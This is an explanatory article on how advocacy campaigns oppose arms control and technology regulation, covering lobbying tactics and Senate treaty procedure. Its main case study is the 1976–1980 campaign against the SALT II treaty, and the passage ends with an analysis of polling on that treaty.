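# Campaigns against arms control and technology regulation, and their effect on public opinion

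## What these campaigns are and how a treaty or law is stopped

Campaigns against arms control and technology regulation try to stop a government from adopting a treaty or law that would limit a weapon, an industry or a technology. American groups have opposed several such measures since the 1970s, including the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases and, since 2023, bills on the safety of artificial intelligence. Companies pay for some of these campaigns and ideological groups pay for others. Supporters of a treaty or law also campaign, with many of the same tools. Whether a campaign worked is a separate question from whether the measure deserved to pass, since a misleading campaign can be effective and a bad treaty can fail for reasons unrelated to its opponents' advertising.

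### The parts of a campaign

An advocacy campaign has a sponsor, the company, trade association, foundation or membership group that pays for it and sets its aim. Sponsors usually assemble a coalition, often with its own name and letterhead, so that farmers or retired officers, for example, object alongside a manufacturer. The coalition recruits experts, such as economists and former officials, whom journalists and committee staff will take seriously. It pays for media, much of it issue advertising, which addresses a policy rather than a candidate and often comes from groups that need not name their donors. It asks constituents to write, phone or attend meetings, while its lobbyists meet legislators in private. If the campaign extends to elections, donors can also give to a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with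 candidates.

Political scientists sort these activities by whom they reach. *Lobbying, inside and out*, a formal model of how interest groups choose their tactics, defines inside lobbying as giving contributions and information to decision-makers, and outside lobbying as advertising and mobilising citizens. For example, a trade association is lobbying from outside when it runs advertisements in a senator's home state that list the senator's phone number. In the model, groups use inside lobbying to change what a reform contains and outside lobbying to influence whether it passes. A sponsor may therefore have weakened the text considerably before the first advertisement runs.

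Some outside lobbying is astroturf, a campaign that an interested party organises and pays for but presents as spontaneous citizen action. Hiding that role distinguishes astroturf from the letters that unions and churches organise openly.

### Where opponents can stop a measure

The executive branch negotiates treaties, so opponents can begin by persuading it to drop a clause or leave the negotiations. A state binds itself to a signed treaty by ratifying it, which in the United States requires the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. The National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records* explains that presidents do not submit executive agreements to the Senate, so opponents of such an agreement have to fight it elsewhere.

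According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a submitted treaty goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can report it favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or decline to act. Unlike a bill, which dies when a two-year Congress ends, a treaty stays with the Senate until senators dispose of it or agree to send it back, so it can remain there for decades without any senator voting against it. If the committee has reported a treaty but the full Senate has not finished with it by the end of the Congress, the committee must report it again.

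If the treaty reaches the floor, senators first consider its text, which they can amend. They then turn to a resolution of ratification, to which they can attach reservations, declarations and understandings that affect how the treaty works. All these changes need only a simple majority. Amending the text can stop the treaty as effectively as voting it down, because the other country signed the original text and would have to accept the new one.

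In the last vote, the resolution passes if at least two thirds of the senators voting vote yes, so a treaty's supporters need at least twice as many votes as its opponents. With 100 senators voting, 67 must vote yes and 34 can block the treaty; with 90 voting, the figures are 60 and 31. Constitution US's *Who Approves Treaties In the United States?*, a popular guide, gives the example of a 1934 vote on a treaty with Canada on the St Lawrence Seaway, in which 46 senators voted for the treaty and 42 voted against. The supporters had a majority but were 13 votes short of the 59 they needed.

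A campaign can stop a treaty with the votes of 34 senators, without winning over most of the public or most of the chamber. If 25 senators dislike the treaty from the start, its opponents need only nine more, and the outcome of a national campaign depends on those nine and what they believe about their own states. The 34 senators can come from as few as 17 states, regardless of how many people live there.

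The Senate nonetheless rarely rejects a treaty outright. The same guide counts 22 rejections between 1825 and 2012. That figure excludes treaties that stalled in committee and those that presidents never submitted because they lacked the votes.

An ordinary federal bill needs only a simple majority in each chamber on the final vote, but it first has to get through committees in both. In the Senate, 41 members can usually hold it up by refusing to end debate. The president can veto it, and an override takes two thirds of both houses. After a law passes, legislators can still repeal it, and voters in some states can strike down a state law by ballot measure. Opponents who lose in a state capital can also seek federal pre-emption, a national law or order that overrides state laws on the same matter. A country can also withdraw from a treaty after joining it, as the United States did in 2002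 when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after thirty years.

### What a campaign can change

Discussions of whether a campaign "worked" tend to run together four effects that can come apart.

People usually take public opinion to mean average opinion, the share of the public that favours a measure. That share depends on whether a poll asks about general or specific support. General support is approval of an aim in principle, such as arms control or rules for AI, while specific support is approval of one named treaty or bill. A campaign can greatly reduce specific support without changing general support.

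Polarisation is a widening gap between the views of different parties' supporters, and it can happen without changing the national average. If 60% of each of two equally large parties favour a treaty, and a year later the figures are 75% and 45%, the average is still 60%. But a senator from the second party now faces primary voters who are less likely to favour the treaty.

Salience is how much an issue matters to voters when they choose candidates or contact legislators. A measure with 70% support can still fail if its supporters rarely think about it and the other 30% care about it more than almost any other issue.

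The remaining effect is on what legislators believe voters think, and there is good evidence that those beliefs are often wrong. *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) used 3,765 surveys of American politicians from 2012 and 2014 to compare their guesses about opinion in their districts with estimates of actual opinion. Politicians of both parties overestimated support for conservative positions, by more than 20 percentage points on gun control, though their guesses tended to be higher in districts where that support really was higher. Pilet and colleagues (2023) found the same conservative bias among a majority of 866 representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland.

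The cause is less certain. Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians hear more from Republicans by mail and telephone. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to report having contacted their House member's office to express an opinion. They found no such skew in politicians' perceptions in earlier decades, when contact was more even. If they are right, the direction of the error can change depending on who is organising. Congressional aides are another channel. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) surveyed senior aides on five policies and found that those with more contact with corporate and conservative groups were less likely to judge their constituents' views correctly. In an experiment in the same survey, aides considered letters from businesses more representative of constituents than letters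 from ordinary constituents. Only 101 aides replied, 9.6% of those invited, so these results are only suggestive.

Officials may also misjudge public opinion without being lobbied. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public*, Alexander Furnas reports that officials, lobbyists and media figures all overestimate how much the public agrees with them. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found some of the same tendency among officials' aides. Lobbying and this tendency could both contribute to the error, but the tendency limits how much of it we can attribute to any campaign.

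Errors of this kind matter because legislators act on their impressions of the public. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents, or one poll of the district, changed how legislators voted. A national campaign operates on a much larger scale.

A campaign can therefore succeed on one of these effects and fail on the rest. Suppose 65% of a state favours a treaty both before and after a campaign. The advertisements have persuaded nobody, but the opponents got 4,000 of their members to phone the senator, the treaty's supporters stayed at home, and the senator now thinks the state is against it. If that senator is one of the nine, the treaty will be defeated, even though a pollster would record the campaign as a failure. A campaign can also change opinion without changing the vote. Advertisements might take ten points off a treaty's support in states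 whose senators had already promised to vote for it.

### Quiet and noisy politics

Sponsors who already have access to officials may prefer that the public take no interest. Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet politics and business power*, studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers, in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. These rules affect jobs and whole industries, yet voters rarely follow them, parties stay out of the issue, and organised managers largely get to write them. Culpepper calls this quiet politics. His chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010) concludes that business power goes down as political salience goes up.

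Mark A. Smith reached a related conclusion in *American Business and Political Power*, a study of American lawmaking since the Second World War. He found that when business unites behind a position, it loses legislative battles unless the public backs it, because the issues that unite business also draw the most press attention.

Public attention does not always hurt business, however. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, recounts a Swiss popular vote on an inheritance tax in which united business associations described the tax as a killer of small and medium-sized firms. The press adopted this description, which helped to turn opinion against the tax. The same associations lost votes on immigration and executive pay. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, argue that people construct an issue's salience, so a campaign can try to raise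 it or keep it low. A new weapons treaty or a bill on AI testing may at first concern only a few dozen specialists, and whichever side expects to lose among them has a reason to take the issue to the public.

### The arguments opponents use

Opponents of a popular aim have an obvious difficulty, and Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, thought that it explained much of what they say. Few people will attack peace or clean air head-on. Critics endorse the aim and attack the means, which in polling terms is an attempt to lower specific support while leaving general support alone. Hirschman, an economist, found three arguments recurring from the French Revolution to the modern welfare state. Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, supplies a current example of each:

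- Perversity: the reform will make the problem worse. A higher minimum wage will leave the poorest workers without jobs.
- Futility: the reform will change nothing. Background checks for gun buyers will not reduce gun violence.
- Jeopardy: the reform will endanger something people already value. A mask mandate will erode individual freedom.

Opponents of an arms treaty can say that it invites attack (perversity), that the other side will cheat (futility), or that it surrenders national independence. The first two arguments conflict, since a measure cannot both backfire and do nothing, and Hirschman observed that different critics usually make them. In a coalition, different members can make each argument.

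Classifying an argument as one of these types does not refute it. Hirschman thought perverse effects were real but much rarer than the popularity of the argument suggests. In his example, seat belts may make some drivers careless but are unlikely to increase total deaths. Sunstein agrees that the evidence sometimes supports all three claims, but complains that people often make them without any. Both say that the left uses these arguments too. *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered* objects to Hirschman's label "reactionary", arguing that he described conservatism in general and that true reactionaries appeal to indignation, decadence and conspiracy.

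Reformers also have a stock argument, that only reform can avert disaster. A Chronicles magazine review of Hirschman's later book describes this argument as "imminent danger" and adds that it is sometimes true. It is a form of crisis framing, which presents a policy choice as a response to an urgent danger. Opponents of arms treaties also use crisis framing when they warn that the country is falling behind a rival. Treaty supporters may then reply with a counter-frame, a different account of what is at stake, such as the danger of an unchecked arms race.

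### The problem of cause

If support for a treaty falls from 65% to 50% during a two-year campaign against it and the treaty then fails, something other than the campaign may have caused the drop and the defeat. A war may have broken out, as the Soviet war in Afghanistan did while SALT II was before the Senate. The president who signed the treaty may have become unpopular and made the treaty unpopular too. Party leaders may have come out against it, and many voters follow leaders they trust. A campaign may also have had more effect than the change in support suggests, because the treaty's supporters were advertising too. Even if support had stayed at 65%, the campaign might have prevented a ten-point rise.

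One remedy is to compare people who saw the campaign with people who did not. If support fell by 15 points in states where the opponents advertised and by 12 points elsewhere, the advertising would seem to account for at most three points of the drop. But this comparison can mislead, because sponsors choose states where they expect to do well instead of picking them at random.

Kollman's *Outside Lobbying* (1998) draws on interviews with more than ninety interest group leaders and policy makers, and compares what groups did with polls on the same issues. It found that leaders most often appealed to the public when they believed the public already agreed with them, though there were important exceptions. If so, campaigns and favourable opinion will occur together even where no campaign has changed anyone's mind. A group that advertises its popularity may still change a legislator's estimate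 of what voters think, but polls of those voters will not show that effect.

No single kind of evidence solves all these problems. Archives and internal documents can establish who paid, what they planned and which audience they had in mind, but they are poor evidence of results, because staff who report to a sponsor have an incentive to claim success. Repeated polls with the same wording can date a change in opinion, and a fall that began before the campaign is hard to attribute to it. However, polls cannot separate causes that arrived in the same month. Roll calls record how each legislator voted, and researchers can compare those votes with party, donations or opinion in the home state. They don't show why legislators voted as they did, and they omit every measure that died in committee. Experiments come closest to establishing cause, because the researcher randomly assigns who sees a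 message. But they usually measure the effect of one message on people who were made to look at it, often within minutes, with no opponent replying and no Senate vote depending on the result.

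## The campaign against the SALT II treaty, 1976–1980

American and Soviet negotiators worked out SALT II over about seven years, under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, in the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Time's April 1979 report *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* lists the terms. Through 1985, each country could have up to 2,250 strategic launchers, which included intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched missiles and long-range bombers. Up to 1,320 of these could carry several independently aimed warheads, and each side could introduce one new type of ICBM. A separate protocol, lasting less than three years, banned the deployment of mobile ICBMs and of longer-range cruise missiles on land or at sea. The United States could keep all of its roughly 2,240 launchers, while the Soviet Union would have to dismantle about 250,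 most of them probably old. This disappointed many supporters of arms control, who gave the treaty only lukewarm support against its determined opponents.

### The opponents

The Committee on the Present Danger was older than the treaty it opposed. The list of its meetings in the Online Archive of California begins on 12 March 1976 and gives 19 October as the official founding date, two weeks before Carter won the presidency. *Committee on the Present Danger records*, the Hoover Institution's guide to the Committee's papers, lists Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence, and Eugene Rostow, a former under secretary of state, as its leading founders. Members joined by invitation, and most were public figures. The Committee took its name from a group that had campaigned for a stronger defence policy during the Korean War.

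The Committee introduced itself to reporters nine days after the election and called for more military spending. A wire story from that day is preserved in SAILDART (1976), an archive of computer files from Stanford. In it, David Packard, a former deputy secretary of defence, suggests raising the defence budget by 2 to 4% after inflation. Nitze, who was advising Carter at the time, thought a larger increase was needed.

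Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, also gave the Committee its start-up grant, according to *Committee on the Present Danger* (1989), a hostile but detailed profile by the International Relations Center. It records $300,000 in grants between 1973 and 1981 from foundations linked to Richard Scaife, an heir to the Mellon fortune. It gives an annual budget only for 1984, after the treaty fight, when 1,100 contributors gave $300,000 and no source could give more than $10,000 a year. That is a small budget for a national campaign. The Committee's main asset was its 193 members, who included former ambassadors, company chairmen and union leaders such as Lane Kirkland of the AFL-CIO. Many were Democrats, so Carter could not easily dismiss them as partisan opponents.

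The American Security Council, a conservative group dating from the 1950s, aimed at a wider public. It ran the Coalition for Peace Through Strength, which brought outside organisations together with members of Congress. The International Relations Center counts 191 legislators in the Coalition, which could therefore lobby from both inside and outside Congress. Letters from 1981 and 1982 in the Reagan Library's *American Security Council and Coalition for Peace through Strength* show that the Council and the Coalition were closely tied. John Fisher, the Council's president, wrote to the White House on the Coalition's letterhead, and the Council's foundation acted as the "educational secretariat" for the Coalition's caucus in Congress. The letterhead listed senators from both parties, retired generals and admirals, the preacher Jerry Falwell and a vice president of McDonnell Douglas, which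 built military aircraft, though the roster may have been different in 1979.

Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State who chaired the Armed Services subcommittee on arms control, was the treaty's leading critic in the Senate. When the Senate approved the first SALT agreement in 1972, it adopted his amendment requiring the next treaty to set equal limits for the United States and the Soviet Union. Carter kept General Edward Rowny, Jackson's choice, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's representative at the talks, but Rowny retired in June 1979 to speak against the treaty.

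In MPR's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Two (SALT II) perspectives* (1979), a radio talk from the month of the signing, a supporter of the treaty complained that these groups had been attacking it for two years and would oppose any agreement with Moscow. They had been attacking it for that long, but the claim that they would oppose any agreement was too sweeping. Nitze had been an arms control negotiator, and Rowny told senators that the two countries could and should negotiate an even-handed treaty.

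### Team B, pamphlets and press work

The opponents' first success was inside the intelligence agencies. In 1976 George Bush, the CIA director, allowed outside experts to write a rival assessment of Soviet forces and intentions. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the group, known as Team B. Its members included Nitze, Lieutenant General Daniel Graham and the strategist William Van Cleave, all already critics of official policy. They concluded that the CIA had underestimated the Soviet Union's drive for military superiority.

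The Committee and Team B had members in common. Powerbase, a wiki critical of such groups, lists Pipes, Nitze, Van Cleave and the former diplomat Foy Kohler as members of both on its page *Committee on the Present Danger*. Team B gave these men the standing of people who had seen the secret evidence, which an ordinary pressure group lacks. The International Relations Center presents the Committee as an outgrowth of Team B, but the dates don't fit well, since the Committee's founders were meeting in March 1976 and Bush approved the Team B exercise only in late May.

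Pipes presented the theme to the public in spring 1977 in *What Is the Soviet Union Up To?*, a Committee pamphlet that received wide and favourable press and television coverage, according to Powerbase. The Committee wrote for people who would repeat its arguments. Tyroler, its director, claimed a mailing list of 14,000 in the 1980s, and about one in sixteen names on it belonged to the press.

Nitze also briefed reporters while the talks continued. In March 1978 he presented *Current SALT II Negotiating Posture* at a Committee press conference, and in December he gave another statement under the same title. Journalists therefore had an opponent's account of the treaty 15 months before Carter signed it. The administration meanwhile limited its own disclosures because officials feared that publicity would upset the negotiations.

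The Hoover Institution notes that the Committee also commissioned opinion polls and used them to support its case. A week after the Committee released a poll in March 1979, two of its leaders, Connell and Nitze, wrote to the Washington Post about a study of public attitudes to the treaty (*Polls Apart on a Study of Attitudes about SALT II*, 1979). The letter's readers included senators and their aides, who had their own interest in what voters thought.

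Other opponents supplied arguments for different audiences. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* (1979), by the policy analyst Jeffrey Barlow, quoted both sides on a series of disputed claims, which made it useful to anyone debating the treaty. In *The Cost Argument and SALT II*, written for her newsletter, the conservative organiser Phyllis Schlafly estimated that the United States could have had 50% more ICBMs for another $110 million if it had dug new silos for its latest missiles instead of reusing old ones. In a speech published by Imprimis as *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations* (1979), the speaker recalled that American troops had trained with wooden rifles before the Second World War.

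### "The SALT Syndrome"

The campaign's most widely seen product was a half-hour film that the American Security Council made in 1979. According to the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979), broadcasters showed it over 500 times. The number of showings is a poor measure of the audience because it doesn't account for the time of day.

The American Archive of Public Broadcasting's transcript of *Salt Syndrome* opens with people giving brief opinions of the treaty. Some like it, some don't, and one says that an average citizen can't know what weapons each side has. The narrator then offers to give the facts.

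The "syndrome" of the title is a habit of disarming without getting anything in return. In the film's account, it began in the 1960s, when Secretary of Defence Robert McNamara retired bombers and froze the number of missiles while the Soviet Union kept building, and Carter made it worse by cancelling the B-1 bomber and closing the country's only ICBM production line. SALT II first comes up almost halfway through, after viewers have heard that the United States is losing the arms race. The film then shows one clip of a speaker defending the treaty's equal ceilings, and the narrator and a series of critics immediately contradict him.

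The film relies heavily on numbers. It credits the Soviet Union with 675 bombers to America's 414, but the Soviet figure includes medium bombers. It puts the ICBM balance at 2,400 to 1,054 by adding 1,000 spare missiles that Soviet crews could supposedly load into used silos. It never compares the two countries' total numbers of strategic warheads, in which the United States was still ahead. One speaker predicts that early in the 1980s the Soviet Union will deploy a particle-beam weapon that throws "giant lightning bolts" at incoming missiles, but no such weapon ever entered service.

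The film's final minutes connect the military balance to viewers' lives. Speakers blame American weakness for the revolution in Iran, the recent oil shortage and rising oil prices. The narrator says the country is in greater danger than it was after Pearl Harbor and tells viewers to call their senators.

Just before that appeal, the film cites a poll in which 77% of registered voters favoured some kind of nuclear arms limitation, but as many as 89% said they would oppose an agreement containing some of SALT II's terms. The narrator concludes that the more Americans learn about the treaty, the more they oppose it. The poll can't show this, because the Council chose which terms to mention and how to word them. The message was still shrewd, because viewers could oppose SALT II while continuing to favour arms control, and a senator who saw the film would hear that voters were against the treaty.

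### What each side spent

The spending figures are weak. The most specific is in the International Relations Center's profile, which relies on Jerry Sanders's *Peddlers of Crisis*, a critical history of the Committee. The profile says that the American Security Council, the Conservative Caucus and the American Conservative Union together spent almost $4 million against the treaty. It does not break this total down by year or group, and the total excludes the Committee's own spending. Platt's *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance* (1982) refers to a "multi-million-dollar campaign" between 1977 and 1979, which is consistent with the $4 million figure. Platt does not explain the basis for his description.

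The budget figures for the treaty's supporters come from an opponent, the Heritage Foundation. Its *The Anti-Defense Lobby Part 3* reports that the Coalition for a New Foreign and Military Policy, which backed SALT II, projected a budget of $143,680 for 1978, including $28,000 for work in the field. *The Anti-Defense Lobby Part 1* describes a planned peace centre with a proposed 1979 budget of $106,400, part of which depended on a donor's conditional pledge.

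Dividing $4 million by the sum of those two budgets gives a ratio of about 16 to 1, but the ratio is unreliable. The budgets were plans, covered causes from arms sales to the test ban as well as SALT, and left out every other group that supported the treaty. They also left out the federal government. Cabinet members toured the country giving speeches for SALT II, the State Department published pamphlets, and officials held conferences on the treaty in several states. Private opponents very probably outspent private supporters, but a president can get television news coverage without paying for it.

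Fitzpatrick (1981) describes a later $5 million television campaign by the American Security Council, but its film was about communism in Latin America.

### The case against the treaty

Opponents had four main technical objections. The first was that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance. The United States relied largely on satellites and on intercepting the data that Soviet missiles transmitted during tests, and the Iranian revolution had just deprived it of listening posts near the test ranges. The strategist Edward Luttwak argued that American intelligence could still count large fixed objects such as uncamouflaged silos, but that almost everything else was uncertain. A speaker in "The SALT Syndrome" compared judging a cruise missile's range from a photograph to judging how far a parked car can travel.

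Opponents of the treaty focused on whether the Soviet Union could cheat, while Carter focused on whether it could gain anything important by cheating. He said the United States would discover, in time to respond, any violation that might affect the strategic balance.

The second objection was that the treaty let the Soviet Union keep launchers for 308 very large ("heavy") ICBMs, while the United States had none and could not build any. Rowny complained that the United States had received nothing in return. But Platt points out that the treaty did not count American missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe that could reach the Soviet Union.

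Opponents also objected to which bombers the treaty counted. They said its ceilings excluded the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber that could reach the United States and land in Cuba, but included more than 200 old American B-52s that were parked in the Arizona desert and would take over a year to get flying. The negotiators had settled the Backfire issue by accepting a Soviet promise not to use it as an intercontinental weapon, but this didn't satisfy critics who distrusted Soviet promises.

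The objection with the widest implications was that American land-based missiles were becoming vulnerable. If all 308 heavy missiles carried ten warheads each, as the film said one model could, they would have 3,080 warheads to aim at 1,054 American silos. A surprise attack might destroy most of those silos and leave a president to choose between surrender and an all-out nuclear war. Nitze and others thought that Soviet leaders would not need to fire their missiles, because both sides would know how such a war might go and Washington would back down in a crisis, as Moscow had done over Cuba in 1962.

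This argument gives little weight to America's missile submarines, which were hard to find and could retaliate after any attack on the silos. It was also unclear how rejecting the treaty would help. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, estimated that without it the Soviet Union could have 3,000 launchers by 1985, 750 more than SALT II allowed. John Lehman, later Reagan's navy secretary, replied with what Hirschman would call a futility argument, that the Soviet Union was already building about as fast as it could, so the treaty would make little difference. Nitze went further with a perversity argument, saying the treaty could raise the risk of war by persuading Americans that they were stronger than they were.

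Much of the dispute was about what to compare the treaty with. The administration asked whether the country was safer with SALT II than without it. Rowny compared the treaty with a better one that he believed the Soviet Union would still accept. The film compared it with the superiority America had in the early 1960s, a standard that any treaty based on equality would fail.

Later intelligence did not support the more alarming forecasts. In 1983 the CIA revised its estimate of the growth in Soviet military spending since 1976 to about 2% a year, roughly half the rate it had reported earlier. A CIA review in 1989 found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had consistently overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces, whereas Team B had accused the agency of understating it. Critics of Team B sometimes overstate their case too. Powerbase, for example, asserts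 that Soviet spending was falling sharply at the time, but the revised figures show slower growth. The treaty's opponents were right that the Soviet Union had more and larger ICBMs than the United States, but their forecast of what would happen next was weaker.

### The treaty in the Senate

The treaty's opponents first tested their strength in early 1977, more than two years before the signing, when Carter nominated Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, as director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and chief SALT negotiator. The Committee and its allies opposed him as too soft. The Senate confirmed him as negotiator by 58 to 40, but 34 senators are enough to block a treaty, so the vote showed that the opponents might be able to defeat SALT II.

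In April 1979 Alan Cranston, the Senate's Democratic whip, counted likely votes on the treaty. Time reported that he found 40 senators strongly for it and ten leaning towards it, 20 firmly against and ten probably against, and 20 undecided. If those leaning either way voted as expected, supporters needed 17 of the undecided senators to approve the treaty, and opponents needed four to block it. John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat, thought that 30 or 35 of his colleagues were undecided. He had doubts himself, mainly because of the lost listening posts in Iran.

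Carter and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed the treaty in Vienna on 18 June. According to the Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty*, Carter sent it to the Senate four days later, and Robert Byrd, the majority leader, wrote to senators about how the debate would run. Rowny testified against the treaty before the Foreign Relations Committee on 12 July, and Nitze did so before the Intelligence Committee on 30 July. In August, Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated SALT I, warned the Armed Services Committee that American land-based missiles were becoming more vulnerable.

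In September news broke of a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba, which hurt the treaty's prospects for a time. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1979), the Foreign Relations Committee began almost daily sessions on 15 October and eventually approved the treaty by 9 votes to 6. That 60% majority was below the two thirds the treaty would need in the full Senate. The committee was not a random sample of the Senate, but its vote showed little sign of momentum.

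Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December 1979, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on the treaty. The Senate never voted on it. The historian Matthew Oyos judges that ratification had become too close to call by the time of the invasion.

Ronald Reagan, who had joined the Committee on the Present Danger in 1979, won the November 1980 presidential election and appointed more than thirty of the Committee's members to his administration. He still abided by SALT II's limits, which disappointed the Committee.

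### Why it failed

Sanders treats the Committee as decisive because of who its members were. In his account, as the International Relations Center quotes it, officials of their rank normally settle foreign policy among themselves, and the two parties then sell the result to the public. Nitze, Rostow and their colleagues instead took a dispute within the foreign policy establishment to the public, and their credentials got them a hearing that an ordinary lobby could not have got. On this view, the treaty lost its best protection when experts no longer agreed that it was safe.

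Platt, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, puts most weight on Carter's mistakes, and most of those he describes came before the signing. In late 1977 and early 1978, officials decided to present SALT II as a modest step towards a more ambitious SALT III, hoping this would sound reasonable. But this approach drew attention to the treaty's flaws and gave liberal senators such as George McGovern little reason to fight for it. Senior Pentagon officials, who were best placed to reassure the public, could not speak in favour of the treaty until Carter submitted it to the Senate.

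The Carter administration also handled individual senators clumsily. In November 1977 Glenn asked for a simple chart of how well the United States could verify each part of the treaty. He got it about eight months later from a mid-level official, without the endorsement of the president or the Joint Chiefs. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, might have brought eight to ten moderates with him if he had backed the treaty. He had risked his career to support Carter's Panama Canal treaties, but Carter campaigned for Baker's opponent in 1978. When Baker offered in spring 1979 to mediate between the White House and sceptical senators, the administration declined.

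Platt also blames delay, some of which the Carter administration caused. In March 1977 it proposed much deeper cuts than the previous administration had discussed, partly to win over Jackson. David Aaron, then a White House official, recalled that the aim was a more stable balance with fewer heavy Soviet missiles (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with David Aaron*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986). Soviet leaders rejected the proposal, and critics measured every later compromise against it. Jackson opposed the treaty anyway. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, later guessed that the Senate would probably have approved SALT II if negotiators had finished it 8 to 12 months earlier. Caldwell's *The dynamics of domestic politics and arms control*, a study based on interviews, concludes that Carter should have completed the treaty quickly and presented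 it as Nixon's.

Platt's evidence is more specific than Sanders's, because he points to particular senators and particular blunders. But he can't show that better treatment would have changed their votes, and he concedes that Baker, who wanted to run for president, might have opposed the treaty whatever Carter did. He also thinks the groups opposing the treaty seem to have influenced both elite and popular attitudes, and that the administration's mistakes made their arguments more credible. Timing is a problem for Sanders's account, because forty senators voted against Warnke only months after the Committee's launch, before most of its pamphlets and two years before the film. Jackson and other critics had doubted arms control since before the launch. The Committee therefore probably didn't create the opposition, though it may well have kept those senators together and given them arguments.

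Two other explanations give the campaign a smaller part. Charles Kupperman, a member of the Committee, argued that the Senate withheld approval because the treaty was bad. Brzezinski blamed Soviet conduct abroad and said that SALT lay "buried in the sands of Ogaden", a region where Moscow had intervened in a war between Ethiopia and Somalia. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan certainly ended the Senate debate, but it cannot explain why the treaty still lacked a secure two-thirds majority after six months in the Senate.

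*The Ratification Premium*, a study of how presidents win approval for arms treaties, suggests that presidents with a reputation for being soft on defence can still get a treaty through, but only by making concessions, often by buying more weapons. On this account, Carter was close to a deal with wavering senators for higher military spending when crises abroad cut the bargaining short. The campaign may therefore have increased the concessions Carter had to make without being able to stop the treaty. Carter had run for president promising to cut the defence budget by $5 billion to $7 billion. By the end of his term he was asking for increases of 3% a year after inflation, the middle of the range that Packard had proposed when the Committee introduced itself in November 1976.

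## Opinion polls taken during treaty debates

Eleven polling organisations asked Americans about strategic arms control and SALT II in 112 surveys between 1972 and 1987. We can therefore compare when opinion changed with the dates of the campaign and of events abroad. Platt uses three series of polls, by NBC News with the Associated Press (NBC/AP), Gallup and Harris.

| Pollster and subject | Date | In favour | Opposed | Not sure |
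|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC/AP, the SALT II treaty | April 1979 | 72% | 19% | 8% |
| NBC/AP, the SALT II treaty | July 1979 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| NBC/AP, the SALT II treaty | September 1979 | 43% | 50% | 7% |
| Gallup, Senate approval of SALT II, "informed" public | March 1979 | 27% | 9% | 9% |
| Gallup, Senate approval of SALT II, "informed" public | March 1980 | 26% | 26% | 9% |
| Harris, a SALT agreement in the abstract | 1977–1979 | 67–80% | not given | not given |

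Support for the treaty fell by 29 points in five months in the NBC/AP polls, but by one point in a year in Gallup's. The two pollsters calculated their percentages from different groups of people.

### What the 72% measured

Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, an MIT doctoral thesis on more than 500 American surveys, reprints the questions. NBC/AP interviewers first asked people whether they had heard or read enough about SALT II to have an opinion. Only those who said yes went on to say whether they favoured it. In the spring poll, 64% of the sample said no. The 72% is therefore 26 people out of every 36 who were left. Platt's July and September figures work out in the same way. This is the series as a share of everyone interviewed, with support among those who had heard enough in the last column:

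| NBC/AP poll, 1979 | Had not heard enough | Favour | Oppose | Not sure | Favour, among those who had heard enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 79% | 13% | 6% | 2% | 62% |
| April or May | 64% | 26% | 7% | 3% | 72% |
| July | 58% | 21% | 17% | 4% | 50% |
| September | 54% | 20% | 23% | 3% | 43% |
| October | 44% | 25% | 26% | 5% | 45% |

Between spring and October, support for the treaty among the whole public went from 26% to 25%, while opposition rose from 7% to 26%. The share of people who felt they had heard enough grew by 20 points, nearly the same as the rise in opposition. Each poll interviewed different people, so we can't tell whether the new opponents were all newcomers to the subject, or whether some were former supporters and newcomers made up for their loss by supporting the treaty.

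Gallup's figures fit this pattern. Support and opposition add up to 45% in 1979 and 61% in 1980, so they also appear to be shares of the whole sample. Opposition nearly tripled between those years, while support did not change.

Graham puts initial support for SALT II at about 40% at most, which is lower than NBC/AP's 72% because his figure is a share of the whole public. One of the series he relies on found that between 33% and 39% of the public had a favourable opinion of the SALT talks from 1975 to 1978. That pollster left out only people who had never heard of the talks, whereas NBC/AP left out everyone who felt too poorly informed to judge. Support began somewhere between a quarter and two fifths of the public, depending on how readily a pollster accepted "I don't know enough" as an answer.

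### General and specific support

In the same five interviews, NBC/AP asked about an unnamed agreement with the Soviet Union to limit nuclear weapons. Graham reports that about 70% favoured one throughout. Because the same people answered both questions, differences between samples can't explain the gap between general and specific support. Part of the gap comes from the filter, because people who knew little about SALT II could say they liked arms control but could not give a view on the treaty.

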